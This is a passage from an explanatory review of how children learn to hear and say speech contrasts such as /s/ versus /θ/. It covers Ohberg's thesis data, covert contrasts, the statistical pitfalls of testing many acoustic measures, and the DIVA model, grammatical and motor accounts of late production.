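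Suppose that Anna's /θ/ averages 12,000 hertz and her /s/ averages 11,000, each with a standard deviation of 500. Her d(a) is $\sqrt{2}\times 1000/\sqrt{500^2+500^2}=2$. Ben has the same averages but standard deviations of 1,000, so his d(a) is 1. If the centroids follow a bell curve, sorting the recordings by centroid alone, with the best possible cut-off, would correctly identify 84% of Anna's and 69% of Ben's.

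The real children's d(a) averaged 1.08. The highest value was 8.28, from a child whose two sounds were 3,570 hertz apart and varied very little. The lowest was −1.27, which was negative because that child's /s/ had a centroid 1,355 hertz higher than the /θ/, the reverse of the usual order. This is a problem for d(a) as a measure of what a child knows, because a child who makes a clear difference in the wrong direction scores lower than one who makes no difference, though the first surely knows more about the contrast.

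### What predicted a correct /s/

Seven of the 48 children could not produce a correct /s/ even with an example to imitate. Ohberg left them out of her main analysis because their results looked very different from the others'. For the remaining 41, she tested how much of the variation in /s/ accuracy the other measures could predict, adding them one at a time.

Repetition speed explained 2.7% of the variation, which is not a reliable effect. SAILS scores explained a further 11.9%, and d(a) for the centroid another 11.0%. Together the measures explained 25.7%.

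The result for repetition speed is poor evidence that control of the mouth doesn't matter. None of the syllables contained /s/, which, unlike "pataka", requires a narrow groove along the tongue. The children also performed about normally for their age, so there was little variation to detect. Ohberg suggests that a better test would measure how precisely children control their tongues while saying /s/.

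The 11.0% for d(a) is also less informative than it looks. Ohberg treats d(a) as a measure of the child's underlying knowledge of the contrast, but she calculated it partly from the same /s/ sounds that she judged for accuracy. A child who says "thick" for "sick" will tend to have a low accuracy score and a small difference between the two sounds, because both measure the same mistake.

The 11.9% for SAILS comes from a separate test and is the best evidence in the thesis that hearing and saying are related. It is smaller than the 21% that Rvachew and Meghann Grawburg found in preschoolers with speech sound disorders (speech errors beyond what is normal for a child's age). Ohberg's sample had no such children, and a narrower range of ability usually produces weaker correlations.

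### Four clusters

Ohberg then grouped the 41 children by whether their own /s/ and /θ/ differed reliably in centroid, in duration, in both or in neither. The table gives each group's averages and adds the seven excluded children, using the individual scores in her appendix.

| How the child's /s/ and /θ/ differed | Children | /s/ correct | SAILS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid and duration | 11 | 89% | 76% |
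| Centroid only | 13 | 88% | 68% |
| Duration only | 11 | 68% | 71% |
| Neither | 6 | 47% | 67% |
| Could not imitate /s/ | 7 | 0% | 74% |

Children who used the centroid, with or without duration, said /s/ correctly more often than those who used neither cue. This makes sense if adult listeners rely mainly on how high-pitched the hiss is. The children who used both cues were also the best listeners of the four clusters, most clearly at the two harder levels of the game. They scored reliably better than those who used only the centroid or neither cue, but not reliably better than those who used only duration.

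Ohberg tested whether children listen for the same cues they use when they speak, and found no evidence that they do. Children who used duration in their own speech did better at level 3 than children who didn't, 71% compared with 62%. But the correct and incorrect recordings at that level did not differ reliably in duration, so the children must have been listening for something else. She also found almost no correlation (0.11) between a child's SAILS score and how well the child separated the two centroids.

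Ohberg judged only 30% of one child's /s/ sounds correct, although the child was in the cluster that used both cues and the recordings showed a reliable difference in both pitch and length. Two children in the duration-only cluster had centroids that differed by more than 1,100 hertz in the reverse direction, so they may have been making a distinction beyond duration.

Two other children scored 90% although their /s/ and /θ/ differed in neither centroid nor duration. Ohberg thinks they made the two sounds audibly different in some other way. But the score covers only /s/, so a child who said "sin" for "thin" would get the same result. One of the two children had average centroids only 18 hertz apart, so there is a real possibility that this child pronounced both sounds as /s/.

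### Seven children who could not say /s/ at all

Stimulability is a child's ability to produce a sound correctly when given a model to imitate. Ohberg counted a child as not stimulable for /s/ only if the child produced no correct /s/ when naming the pictures, in the general articulation test, or when trying to hold a long "sss" after hearing someone else do it. Eight children scored 0% in picture naming, but one of them produced a correct /s/ elsewhere, so the naming score alone would have understated what that child could do.

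The seven children who failed every check had an average SAILS score of 74%, slightly higher than the average for the other 41. They included the best listener of all 48 children, who scored 87%, and two of the next three. These three children could tell a good "Sue" from a bad one better than nearly all of their peers but couldn't say a good one themselves, which is about as clear a case of good perception with poor production as a study like this can provide.

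Leaving these children out changes the main result. Among the 41 who could say /s/ at least sometimes, the correlation between SAILS score and /s/ accuracy was 0.31. With all 48 children included, Ohberg's individual scores give a correlation of about 0.09. Her decision to exclude them is defensible, since an earlier study by Rvachew and colleagues had found stimulability to be independent of speech perception, and a child who can't make a sound at all may have a different problem from one who makes it inconsistently. But the link between hearing /s/ well and saying it accurately then holds only for children who can already produce the sound, and hearing it well hadn't helped the others to say it, at least not yet.

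Failing to imitate a sound doesn't prove that a child is physically unable to make it. Ohberg cites a theory by Joan Kwiatkowski and Lawrence Shriberg that distinguishes capability from focus, which includes the child's motivation and effort to change how they speak. A five-year-old who produces a poor "sss" on request may lack the tongue control or see no reason to try. Ohberg did not measure focus, so she could not tell which explanation applied to these seven children.

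### Good speech with poor hearing

A few of Ohberg's children had the opposite profile of good production and poor perception, which no child in the 1989 study had. They seemed to realise that some of the recordings were wrong, but their judgments were inconsistent. If these children really couldn't hear what makes a good /s/, then accurate speech doesn't require accurate perception.

The number of children who said /s/ well but were poor listeners depends on the cutoff score. Earlier studies with SAILS had used 70% to separate good listeners from poor ones. By that standard, eight of the children who said /s/ correctly at least 90% of the time were poor listeners. But all eight scored between 65% and 68%, so one or two more correct answers would have put most of them in the good group.

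The test may also have underestimated these children's perception. Ohberg tested children in daycares, schools and a private house, which were not always quiet, and noise affects children's hearing of speech more than adults'. SAILS also includes many different errors, most of which these children had probably never made. A child might know how /s/ differs from /θ/ and still be unsure about a stranger's slushy "Sue". These exceptions are a reason to doubt any strict rule that hearing must come first, but they are too few and too close to the cut-off to show that it often doesn't come first.

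### How common perception problems are

The best overall estimate comes from a review of the field by Hearnshaw, Baker and Munro (2019), *Speech perception skills of children with speech sound disorders*, which found 73 studies of preschool and early school-age children. In 60 of them, the researchers reported that some or all of the children with speech sound disorders had difficulty perceiving speech. A study counts towards the 60 even if only a few of its children had difficulty, so these figures don't give the proportion of children affected.

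Hearnshaw and colleagues also combined the results of studies in which children judged whether a word was correct, as they do in SAILS. Children with speech sound disorders did significantly worse than their peers. The average difference was 1.14 standard deviations, according to figures the reviewers gave in 2023. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, about 13% of the children with disorders would score above the average for children with normal speech. The reviewers conclude that some, but not all, children with speech sound disorders have difficulties with perception.

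Even that average may be too high, because it rests on only eight results and researchers who find a large difference are generally more likely to publish it. In *The speech perception skills of children with and without speech sound disorder*, a 2018 study of 25 Australian children, Hearnshaw, Baker and Munro found that the 12 with speech sound disorders perceived speech less accurately than the other 13. Both groups made most of their listening errors on /s/ and on the "r" sound, so /s/ seems to be hard to judge even for children who speak normally.

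When Hearnshaw and colleagues tested 61 children in 2023, the difference was much smaller. The 30 children with speech sound disorders judged an average of 144 out of 192 words correctly, and the other 31 judged 153 correctly. This gap of about half a standard deviation was not statistically significant. The children with disorders also varied more, with a standard deviation of 23 words compared with 15.

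Vocabulary may explain part of this. Nearly half of the 61 children had unusually large vocabularies for their age, including 12 of those with speech sound disorders, and children with large vocabularies did better on the listening task. When the researchers used the children's scores instead of dividing them into groups, accuracy in speech explained 16.7% of the variation in listening and vocabulary explained 20.3%. Much of this overlapped, so together they explained 27.1%.

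Locke's idea that children mishear the particular sounds they mispronounce has mixed support. Among the children with disorders in the 2023 study, those who were worse at saying "k" and "sh" were also worse at judging them, but the study found no such relation for "ch" or "r". In an earlier study that Hearnshaw and colleagues review, children who dropped the final consonants of words were no worse at hearing final consonants than other children with speech sound disorders. Other researchers think most of these children have broader difficulties with perception. The 2023 study could not settle the matter because every child judged the same four sounds, even those who already pronounced some of them correctly.

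## Contrasts that children produce but adults do not hear

Speech therapists usually score a child's pronunciation by writing down what they hear. If a child says "sick" slightly differently from "thick" but both sound like "thick", the child gets the same score as one who pronounces them identically. Such a difference is called a covert contrast. According to Bang, Clayards and Goad, Shari Baum and James McNutt studied children aged five to eight whose /s/ sounded like /θ/, and found in 1990 that it still differed acoustically from the children's /θ/ in words like "thick".

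A child who produces a difference that adults do not hear may know more than they can tell from his speech. That depends on whether the difference is real and whether it means anything to the child.

### Measuring the difference

The simplest example involves voice onset time, the delay in voicing that separates /b/ from /p/. *Adult perception of stop consonant voicing in American-English-learning toddlers* (Hitchcock and Koenig, 2021) gives typical English delays of up to about 20 milliseconds for /b/ and /d/, and 40 or more for /p/ and /t/. Children learning English at first use short delays for nearly all of these sounds, so their "pie" tends to sound like "bye".

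To look for a covert contrast, a researcher records the child saying both words many times and measures the delay in each recording. The researcher must then sort the measurements by the word the child was trying to say, not the word an adult heard. Suppose the delays average 10 milliseconds for "bye" and 18 for "pie", with a standard deviation of 6 for each. An adult will hear both words as "bye" nearly every time. With 15 recordings of each word, the difference between the averages is about 3.7 times its standard error, which is unlikely to be due to chance. With only four recordings of each, it is 1.9 times the standard error, and most researchers would report no reliable difference. A short recording session can therefore miss a contrast that the child makes.

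### From one cluster to two

In 1980 Marlys Macken and David Barton published a study of four American children whom they had recorded every two weeks from the age of about eighteen months. They described three stages:

1. The child's delays form one cluster in the short range, whichever consonant the child is attempting.
2. The delays form two clusters, with longer ones for /p/ than for /b/, but both clusters fall in the range that adults hear as /b/.
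3. The two clusters lie on either side of the adult boundary, and adults hear two sounds.

The second stage is a covert contrast. This sequence resembles the one that secondary accounts credit to Rvachew, but Macken and Barton followed the same children over time and measured only their speech. Rvachew's three patterns classify the errors of different children and include how those children hear the contrast. Her third pattern also involves nonstandard acoustic cues, whereas a child at Macken and Barton's second stage uses the standard cue but makes the difference too small for adults to hear.

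Children don't necessarily progress steadily through the stages. Hitchcock and Koenig (2015), in *Longitudinal Observations of Typical English Voicing Acquisition in a 2-Year-Old Child*, recorded one child in 25 sessions, two weeks apart. They concluded that voicing may fluctuate for months or years before it settles.

Macken and Barton also assumed that adults couldn't hear the difference at the second stage, and reported that they didn't think they could hear it themselves. In 2021, Hitchcock and Koenig tested how adults hear consonants spoken by two-year-olds by playing recordings to graduate students in speech therapy. The students' boundaries between sounds were comparable to those in earlier work on adult speech, which supports the assumption as a rough guide. But the recordings also contained other cues to voicing, such as the pitch at the start of the vowel, which may have influenced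 what the students heard.

Whether adults hear a child's contrast can depend on how familiar they are with the child's speech. A 1982 study by Edith Maxwell and Gary Weismer examined a boy of nearly four. Transcribers had written /d/ for twenty different consonants and clusters in his speech. His voicing delays averaged 9 milliseconds in words that should begin with /d/, 24 in words with other voiced sounds, and 34 in words with voiceless sounds such as /t/. Listeners who didn't know him mostly heard /d/ throughout, but the student therapists who had worked with him answered /t/ significantly more often than /d/ for the voiceless group.

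### A girl who said /t/ for /k/

Voice onset time is a single number, but the difference between /t/ and /k/ depends on where the tongue makes contact, which affects the whole spectrum of the burst of noise that follows. In *Statistical analysis of word-initial /k/ and /t/*, Forrest, Weismer and colleagues (1990) compared four children with phonological disorders, who all seemed to say /t/ for /k/ ("tea" for "key"), with four children whose speech was normal for their age. All eight were between three and a half and six and a half years old.

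The researchers analyzed the first 40 milliseconds of each consonant's noise in 10-millisecond steps. At each step they calculated the spectrum's average frequency, its skewness (how lopsided it is) and its kurtosis (how sharply it peaks). They then used a statistical program to find the weighted sum of these numbers that best separated /t/ from /k/ in the children with normal speech. The resulting rule sorted about 82% of those children's consonants correctly.

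The rule showed no difference between /t/ and /k/ in the other group as a whole. Individually, three of the four children made no measurable distinction either, but the fourth, a girl the paper calls K.R., did. The normal children's rule correctly sorted all 13 of her attempts at /t/ but only 8 of her 17 attempts at /k/. A rule fitted to her own speech correctly sorted all 13 attempts at /t/ and 13 of the 17 at /k/. It relied on skewness and kurtosis, while the normal children's rule relied mainly on average frequency. K.R. seemed to distinguish the two sounds, but not in the way English speakers usually do.

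The children then had therapy on sounds other than /k/. Afterwards, only K.R. used /k/ as adults do. According to the paper's abstract, the other three showed no knowledge of the contrast, but in the results section two of them are reported to have produced some correct /k/ sounds, though inconsistently. The outcomes therefore differed less sharply than the abstract suggests. Adults accepted K.R.'s new /k/, but only 27% of her attempts fitted the acoustic pattern of normal children's /k/.

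The main weakness is that the researchers had only 30 recordings of K.R. from before therapy, but at least a dozen measurements of each. If 26 recordings are assigned to two groups by coin toss, some weighted sum of twelve measurements will separate the groups perfectly half the time. K.R.'s rule used fewer than twelve measurements, and accuracy was almost as high when Forrest and colleagues classified each recording with a rule built from the others. This check is less reassuring if the program had already picked the best measurements using all 30 recordings, and the researchers advise caution. The earlier rule correctly classified only about 65% of her recordings from after therapy, either because her speech had changed or because the rule had never been as accurate as it seemed.

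The word lists were not perfectly matched either. "Key", "keen" and "cot" were matched with "tea", "teen" and "tot", but "two" had no match, and its rounded vowel changes the sound of the consonant before it. This mismatch probably doesn't explain the result, since the other three children had the same list and showed no difference.

### Six toddlers and five measurements

Li, Edwards and Beckman (2009), in *Contrast and covert contrast*, looked for covert contrasts in two- and three-year-olds whose speech was developing normally. Children in Ohio and Japan repeated familiar words that began with /s/ or "sh" (the Japanese "sh" differs slightly from the English one). A phonetician who spoke the child's language judged each sound by ear. When they made errors, English-speaking children tended to say /s/ for "sh", and Japanese-speaking children tended to do the reverse.

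Fifteen English-speaking and 18 Japanese-speaking children failed to reach 75% correct on both sounds. The researchers measured five acoustic properties, four describing the hiss and one describing a resonance at the start of the next vowel. They credited a child with a covert contrast if the phonetician consistently heard both sounds as the same one but at least one property differed reliably between them. Four English-speaking and two Japanese-speaking children met that standard. In an earlier analysis, reported in a conference abstract by Li, the counts were five and two.

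Five of the six children marked the difference with something other than the centroid, the average frequency of the hiss. In the English-speaking adults, the centroid alone perfectly separated /s/ from "sh". One English-speaking child's sounds differed only in the resonance of the vowel, and one Japanese-speaking child's only in kurtosis, a measure of how peaked the sound's spectrum is. Li and colleagues take this to mean that children may first mark a contrast with a cue that adults don't attend to.

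But the more properties researchers test, the more likely it is that one will differ by chance. Suppose a child makes no difference at all between the two sounds, and each test has the usual 5% risk of a false positive. If the five tests are independent, the chance that at least one will be positive is

$$1-(1-0.05)^5\approx 0.23$$

Among 33 children like this, we would expect seven or eight false positives, which is more than the six covert contrasts found. That is the worst case, since measurements of the same hiss tend to rise and fall together. If all five measurements were perfectly correlated, we would expect fewer than two false positives. The researchers may also have tested fewer than 33 children, since they looked for covert contrasts only in those who made the typical error for their language. Some of the six contrasts may well be real, but we can't tell from the count how many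 or which ones.

A researcher can reduce this risk by choosing one measurement in advance, or by lowering the threshold for each of the five tests to 1%. The evidence is more convincing still if the same child, recorded again, shows the same difference in the same property. Anyone who searches a language model's activations for a piece of information needs similar safeguards, since there are far more numbers to search through.

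### What transcription leaves out

Phonetic transcription usually gives each sound a single symbol, so a transcriber who hears something between /t/ and /k/ has to pick one. Some children who seem to say /t/ for /k/ are touching the tongue to the roof of the mouth in the places for both sounds at once, or somewhere in between. Namasivayam, Kent and colleagues use such evidence in *Reevaluating the classification of pediatric speech sound disorders* (2025) to argue that therapists should measure children's speech with instruments and stop classifying disorders mainly by ear. They add that listeners tend to hear what they expect, and even fill in sounds that aren't there.

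Clinical training may not help listeners hear these contrasts. In one study they review, listeners rated children's consonants on a nine-point scale between two sounds. Instrumental measurements had shown some of the consonants to be intermediate. Less experienced therapists and people with no clinical training gave these consonants intermediate ratings, while experienced therapists more often chose one end of the scale. This seems to conflict with the finding that student therapists could partly hear the boy's hidden /t/. Perhaps working with one child makes a listener sensitive to that child's differences, while years of transcribing create a habit of choosing one symbol or another.

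A continuous scale recovers some of what transcription misses because listeners don't have to choose one sound or the other. If a child's failed /s/ sounds mostly like /θ/ with a trace of /s/, and the child's true /θ/ has no such trace, a listener who has to choose will write /θ/ for both. The same listener may place the failed /s/ slightly nearer "s" when marking a point on a line between "s" and "th". A single mark is weak evidence, but an average over many listeners and recordings can be reliable.

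In 2010, Benjamin Munson and colleagues had adults rate children's speech sounds along a line. *Quantifying the Robustness of the English Sibilant Fricative Contrast in Children* (Holliday, Reidy and colleagues, 2015) reports that the adults rated a /θ/ said in place of /s/ as less like /θ/ than a correct /θ/, even though the transcriber had written the same symbol for both. Adults could partly hear these differences, so whether a contrast counts as covert depends on how researchers ask people to listen.

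Holliday and colleagues found that transcription also hides differences among sounds marked as correct. They recorded 81 children aged two to five and had adults rate some of the /s/ and "sh" sounds that the transcriber had accepted. Adults gave better ratings to sounds from children whose /s/ and "sh" overlapped less in centroid, the average frequency of the sound.

Instruments are needed as well as ratings because a difference may be too small for any listener to hear. But instruments can measure dozens of properties, and a researcher who tests many of them is more likely to find a difference by chance than one who uses a single rating scale. Namasivayam and colleagues' case for instruments would be stronger if therapists also agreed beforehand which measurements count.

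### Whether children hear their own contrasts

*Children's perception of their own speech* (2018), a study of Polish fricatives, raises the possibility that children hear distinctions in their own speech that adults don't. That could be one reason the boy with the toy fish rejected an adult's "fis".

Roepke and Brosseau-Lapré (2019), in *Perception of sibilants by preschool children with overt and covert sound contrasts*, tested this idea with English /s/ and "sh". They compared preschool children with typical speech, children with a speech sound disorder who made this contrast, and children with a disorder who merged the two sounds. Each child identified words from minimal pairs, such as "sip" and "ship", in recordings of children with typical speech, children with a disorder, and the listening child.

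The children with a disorder who made the contrast performed much like the typical children, both on their own recordings and on other children's. The children who merged the sounds did worse than both other groups with every set of talkers, and no better than guessing on their own recordings. Acoustic analysis showed that some of them made a covert contrast, but these children identified their own words no more accurately than those who made no measurable difference.

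A child whose two words are acoustically identical can't score above chance on recordings of them, so that part of the result was inevitable. But children with a covert contrast gained nothing from it, and the whole group did poorly even on recordings in which other children made the difference clearly. These findings are more informative because they count against the idea that these children hear the contrast well and only fail to produce it.

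The lack of an advantage could still have several explanations. Some of the covert contrasts may have been false positives. The comparison was within one of three groups, which may have included too few children to detect a modest advantage. Children can also fail an identification test like this one despite hearing a difference, so a discrimination test on the same recordings would help show whether they heard it.

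Other evidence doesn't suggest that children have special insight into their own speech. In *Perception-production relationship in children with phonological disorder during speech therapy*, 16 children learning an "l" and a tapped "r" did not differ significantly in how accurately they judged their own words and other people's. *Speech Production From a Developmental Perspective* argues that children don't consciously compare their speech with adults' until about the age of four, and that even then the adjustments they make when researchers disturb their speech don't last. A child could therefore move his mouth differently for "sip" and "ship" for months without noticing that the two words sound different.

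### From a near miss to knowledge

A covert contrast is most relevant to the third of the four senses of knowing a contrast, that the child aims at a difference when speaking. If the contrast shows up again in a second recording, the child must somehow be treating the two sets of words differently. The most natural explanation is that the child has stored them differently.

That explanation is weaker when the child has just heard an adult say the word, because the child might carry over a trace of the adult's pronunciation without having stored the difference. Li and colleagues asked children to repeat recorded words exactly as they heard them, and Forrest and colleagues usually had the experimenter say each word first. Asking children to name pictures avoids this problem, as long as no one says the word first.

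Even a well-established covert contrast doesn't show which sound the child is aiming for. Bang and colleagues suggest that children may be aiming for the adult sound but producing it in unusual ways because they can't yet control their mouths well enough. Alternatively, a child may have stored a target that differs from the adult one and be producing it accurately. K.R.'s recordings fit both accounts. Her /k/ was more variable than the normal children's, which suggests limited skill, but it still had an unusual pattern after adults had begun to accept it.

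A 1993 study by Ann Tyler and colleagues found that children with a phonological disorder who made a covert contrast progressed faster in therapy than children who made none. This is good reason to think that many covert contrasts are more than noise. But the finding doesn't prove that the children knew more about the words, because better tongue control could also explain both the contrast and the faster progress. The lack of a covert contrast doesn't prove ignorance either, since three of the best listeners in Ohberg's study couldn't produce a correct /s/ at all.

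Nobody tested whether K.R. could hear the difference between /t/ and /k/. Forrest and colleagues assumed that all four children had heard and stored the adult forms correctly, which is risky given the later results of Roepke and Brosseau-Lapré.

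## Why accurate production comes late, and what training changes

Children can hear many speech contrasts years before they say them correctly, and researchers disagree about what children still have to learn. The four main explanations each give a different answer, so they also differ on which kind of practice should help.

| Explanation | What the child lacks | What to expect | What should help |
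|---|---|---|---|
| Limited motor control | Skill in moving the tongue and lips | The child fails at a hard sound in every word, even when imitating | Practice at making the sound |
| Imprecise auditory target | A precise idea of how the word should sound | The child also accepts wrong versions from other people | Practice at listening |
| Restrictive grammar | The adult ranking of constraints on speech | The child makes regular errors but understands words normally | Noticing that adults say the word differently |
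| Missing link | Knowledge of which movements make which sounds | The child hears well and moves the tongue well, but can't match a sound | Trying out movements and hearing the results |

### Limited motor control

To say /s/, a speaker forms a groove along the tongue that directs a jet of air at the ridge behind the teeth, whereas /θ/ needs no groove. Boersma (2000), in *Phonetically-driven acquisition of phonology*, treats /s/ as harder to pronounce, which would explain why many children say "thick" for "sick". He attributes the much greater use of /s/ across languages to its louder noise (by 10 to 15 decibels) and to the years of practice that make it almost as easy as /θ/ for adults. The American "r" is harder still. McAllister Byun and Tiede (2017), in *Perception-production relations in later development of American English rhotics*, note that most speech sounds need one main narrowing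 of the vocal tract, while "r" needs the tongue to make two. Children typically master it only after the age of eight.

Amahl, the boy in Smith's study, said "puggle" for puddle but "puddle" for puzzle. He could produce a "d" before an "l", so poor tongue control alone doesn't explain why he mispronounced puddle.

Other words in the study are also hard to explain by tongue control alone. Amahl could say the "l" in lorry, but he began light with a "d" and like with a "g". At one stage side and light sounded the same, because he began both with "d". Then he learned to say light correctly, and the two words differed. Soon afterwards he started replacing "s" with "l", so both words came out as "light". A child whose tongue control is simply improving shouldn't lose a distinction he has already mastered.

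A defender of the motor account could reply that difficulty depends on the whole word. "Gike" for like begins and ends with a consonant made at the back of the mouth, which may be easier than moving the tongue from front to back. That doesn't explain puzzle and puddle, but mishearing might. Marlys Macken's 1980 paper *The child's lexical representation* re-examined Smith's records and argued that Amahl had misheard words like puddle and stored them with a "g". He would then have said "puggle" because he thought that was the word, and "puddle" for puzzle because he couldn't yet say "z". Mishearing could also explain the child who said "thick" for sick and "fick" for thick, since /θ/ and /f/ are easy to confuse by ear. So these pairs refute the motor account only if the child had stored both words correctly.

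### An imprecise auditory target

A child with good tongue control may still have too vague an idea of the sound to aim for. The most detailed version of this explanation comes from DIVA (Directions Into Velocities of Articulators), a computer model of how the brain controls speech. Rowe and Guenther (2026), in *Using the DIVA model to better understand speech motor disorders*, describe how the model learns:

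1. It babbles, making random movements of a simulated mouth, and learns how each movement sounds and feels. It also learns, as *The importance of deep speech phenotyping for neurodevelopmental and genetic disorders* explains, which corrective movement goes with which error.

2. It takes in fluent speech and builds an auditory target for each sound. The target is a region and not a single point, because acceptable versions of a sound vary.
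3. It attempts the sound, compares the result with the target and corrects the movement.
4. It adds part of each correction to a stored motor command, so the next attempt starts closer to the target.
5. Once it has produced the sound successfully, it learns how a correct version feels, and can use touch and position as well as hearing to check later attempts.

With enough practice, speakers rely almost entirely on the stored commands. They have to, because they can say "dilapidated" in about a second, or less than 100 milliseconds per sound, while a correction based on hearing takes 100 to 150 milliseconds. This is also why adults who lose their hearing can still speak intelligibly, whereas a child who can't hear errors has trouble learning the commands.

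A simplified equation shows why the width of the target matters. Let $x_n$ be the average frequency of the hiss on a child's $n$th attempt at "sh", $e_n$ the distance by which it overshoots the top of the target region (zero if it falls inside), and $\lambda$ the share of the correction that the child stores:

$$x_{n+1}=x_n-\lambda e_n$$

Suppose a child says "fis" for fish, with a hiss at 8,000 hertz, and each correction removes a fraction $\lambda$ = 0.25 of the error. If the child's target for "sh" runs from 4,000 to 6,000 hertz, the error is 2,000 hertz and the next attempt comes out at 7,500. After ten corrections the hiss is at about 6,100 hertz. But if the target runs from 4,000 to 8,500 hertz, the error is zero and the child has no reason to change the sound.

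DIVA therefore predicts that children who hear a contrast more precisely also produce it more distinctly. McAllister Byun and Tiede tested this with 33 children aged 9 to 14, who identified synthetic words between "rake" and "wake" in two voices. Better listeners produced a clearer "r", but this relation appeared for only one of the two voices.

Experiments that alter how children hear their own speech are more informative. In a study by Douglas Shiller and Marie-Lyne Rochon, reviewed by McAllister Byun and Tiede, a computer shifted a resonance of children's vowels and played the speech back almost at once. The children, aged five to seven, partly compensated by changing how they spoke. Those who then practised hearing differences in that resonance compensated more, while those who practised hearing an unrelated contrast did not. The first group must already have been able to make the larger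 adjustment with their mouths, since they had practised only listening.

Hayo Terband and colleagues found a different problem in Dutch children aged four to eight with a speech sound disorder. When the computer shifted two resonances, these children did not compensate for either shift, as typically developing children did. For one shift, they changed their speech in the wrong direction, which made the error larger. They seem to have registered the change but been unable to make the right movement in response. More listening practice might do little for such children.

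### A grammar that restricts speech

Smolensky's single grammar, which simplifies words in speech but not in comprehension, can be written as a ranking of constraints. The two highest are structural constraints, which forbid consonants at the end of a syllable and consonants made with the back of the tongue, such as "k". Below them are two faithfulness constraints, which require pronouncing every stored sound and adding none that isn't stored. The table shows how this ranking applies to "cat".

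| Stored word | Spoken form | Structural constraints | Faithfulness constraints | When speaking | When listening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | "ta" | Satisfied | Broken | Wins | Not a candidate |
| cat | "cat" | Broken | Satisfied | Loses | Wins |
| "skatty" | "cat" | Broken | Broken | Not a candidate | Loses |

The structural constraints determine which of the first two rows wins when the child speaks. The last two rows tie on those constraints when the child listens, so faithfulness determines the winner.

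Smolensky cites Amahl's puzzle and puddle as evidence against the motor account, but they are also awkward for a grammar this simple. If structure always outranks faithfulness and "puggle" has a better structure than "puddle", then Amahl should have said "puggle" for both words. A finer ranking avoids this:

1. Don't say "z", and don't turn a "z" into a "g".
2. Don't say "d" before "l".
3. Don't turn a "z" into a "d", or a "d" into a "g".

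When the target word is "puzzle", both "puzzle" and "puggle" break a top-ranked constraint, so the output is "puddle". When the target is "puddle", "puddle" breaks the second constraint and "puggle" breaks only the lowest, so the output is "puggle". The grammar can now describe this pair of outputs, but only because it includes a constraint chosen to fit them.

Smolensky's account of listening has problems too. Boersma (1999), in *Phonology-semantics interaction in OT, and its acquisition*, argues that a single grammar fails when a word's pronunciation changes with context. In Dutch, for example, *rad* (wheel) ends in a "t" sound when said alone, just like *rat* (rat). A listener who always chose the stored word closest to the sound would understand *rat* even in a sentence about something that turns, so comprehension must also take meaning into account. Smolensky suggests in a footnote that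 his approach could handle such words by evaluating all the related forms of a word together. Hale and Reiss, in *Formal and Empirical Arguments Concerning Phonological Acquisition*, also object to how the account matches sounds with stored words and question how a child could learn the stored forms.

The evidence for such grammars was also thin. Gierut, in *Experimental Validation of OT Solutions to the Comprehension–Production Dilemma*, points out that linguists had proposed them without data on both perception and production from the same child. Where such data exist, the grammars fit some children better than others. Three of the best listeners in Ohberg's study couldn't say /s/ at all, as one would expect if something other than hearing held them back. But the children in Roepke and Brosseau-Lapré's study who merged /s/ and "sh" also had trouble identifying words containing those sounds,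 so a restriction on speech alone can't explain their errors.

Boersma offers an alternative that combines grammar with motor skill, in which children acquire constraints against particular sounds rather than being born with them. When a child discovers what a tongue movement does, a high-ranked constraint against making that movement enters the grammar. Each time the child notices that an adult's version of a word differs from his own, he slightly lowers the ranking of the constraints that block the adult version. If this is right, it makes little sense to ask whether "thick" for sick is a motor error or a grammatical one, since the constraint exists only because the movement is difficult.

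### Two kinds of knowledge and a link between them

A child might know what /s/ sounds like and be able to make the right movement, yet not know that this movement produces that sound. Munson, Edwards and Beckman, in *Phonological Knowledge in Typical and Atypical Speech and Language Development*, distinguish knowing how sounds vary and which category they belong to (perceptual knowledge) from knowing how to make them (articulatory knowledge). They propose that a third layer connects the two with each other and with words. It develops as children learn vocabulary. A child who knows *sun*, *sick* and *sock* can begin to treat /s/ as a unit, which makes it easier to say a new word after hearing it.

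The connection between movement and sound is complicated because different movements can produce the same sound. Some English speakers curl the tongue tip back for "r", and others bunch the tongue up. Adults holding a small block between their back teeth adjust their other movements and still speak almost normally. Jan Edwards found in 1992 that children with phonological impairments adjusted less well than their peers. This suggests they knew less about other ways to make the same sound, though weaker motor control could also explain the result.

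Munson and colleagues also tested the third layer by asking children to repeat made-up words, some with common sound sequences such as "sk" and others with rare ones such as "shk". A child who has learned sounds as separate units should be able to combine them in new ways, and so have less trouble with the rare sequences. Children with phonological impairments repeated all the words less accurately than other children, but rare sequences lowered accuracy by about the same amount in both groups. Munson and colleagues conclude that many of these children lack perceptual and articulatory knowledge more than knowledge of sounds as units. This is some evidence against the idea that speech disorders are mainly problems of abstract phonology, although the test measures how well children recombine sounds, not whether they have constraints like Smolensky's.

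### When production comes first

Accurate hearing does not always come before accurate speech. In 1982 Amy Sheldon and Winifred Strange reported that some Japanese adults learning English pronounced /r/ and /l/ more accurately than they could identify them by ear. Japanese has one sound where English has these two, and learners often find them hard to tell apart.

An adult learner has help that a toddler doesn't. The spelling of "rock" and "lock" shows which sound each word needs, and a teacher can explain where to put the tongue. Someone with that information can learn to produce a contrast without relying on hearing. The study shows that good perception isn't strictly necessary for good production, but it doesn't show that young children often learn to speak this way. Ohberg's few good speakers with poor listening scores are more relevant evidence, but their scores were too near the cut-off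 to settle the question.

Woon, Seidl and Earle (2026), in *Bite-block effects on native s/ʃ and English r/l in child speakers*, studied 39 Japanese children aged 8 to 12. The children identified English /r/ and /l/ correctly about 59% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Yet when they repeated words after a recording, their /r/ and /l/ differed measurably. The distance between two resonances, the usual acoustic measure, differed by 137 hertz on average between the children's /r/ and /l/, compared with about 1,230 hertz for the speaker they were copying.

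The children had just heard each word, so they may have copied some of its sound without knowing which category the sound belonged to. That could explain why they seemed able to produce a contrast they could barely hear. The children who identified the sounds better also made a larger difference between them, as DIVA would predict.

The same study suggests that the mouth can affect what a listener perceives. The children repeated the words again, holding a silicone block between their front teeth while listening and removing it before speaking. The average difference between /r/ and /l/ disappeared, and the difference between their native /s/ and "sh" shrank from 2,947 to 2,460 hertz. Every child did this part last, so tiredness or boredom may have contributed, although the researchers found no decline across repeated attempts in the first part.

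Woon and colleagues also describe an experiment with six-month-olds that is harder to explain by fatigue. A teething toy that restricted the tongue tip disrupted the babies' ability to tell apart two Hindi consonants that differ in where the tongue tip goes, but a toy that restricted only the lips did not. The babies had never produced these consonants, so the mouth may influence how children perceive speech sounds even before they learn to say them.

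### Listening practice

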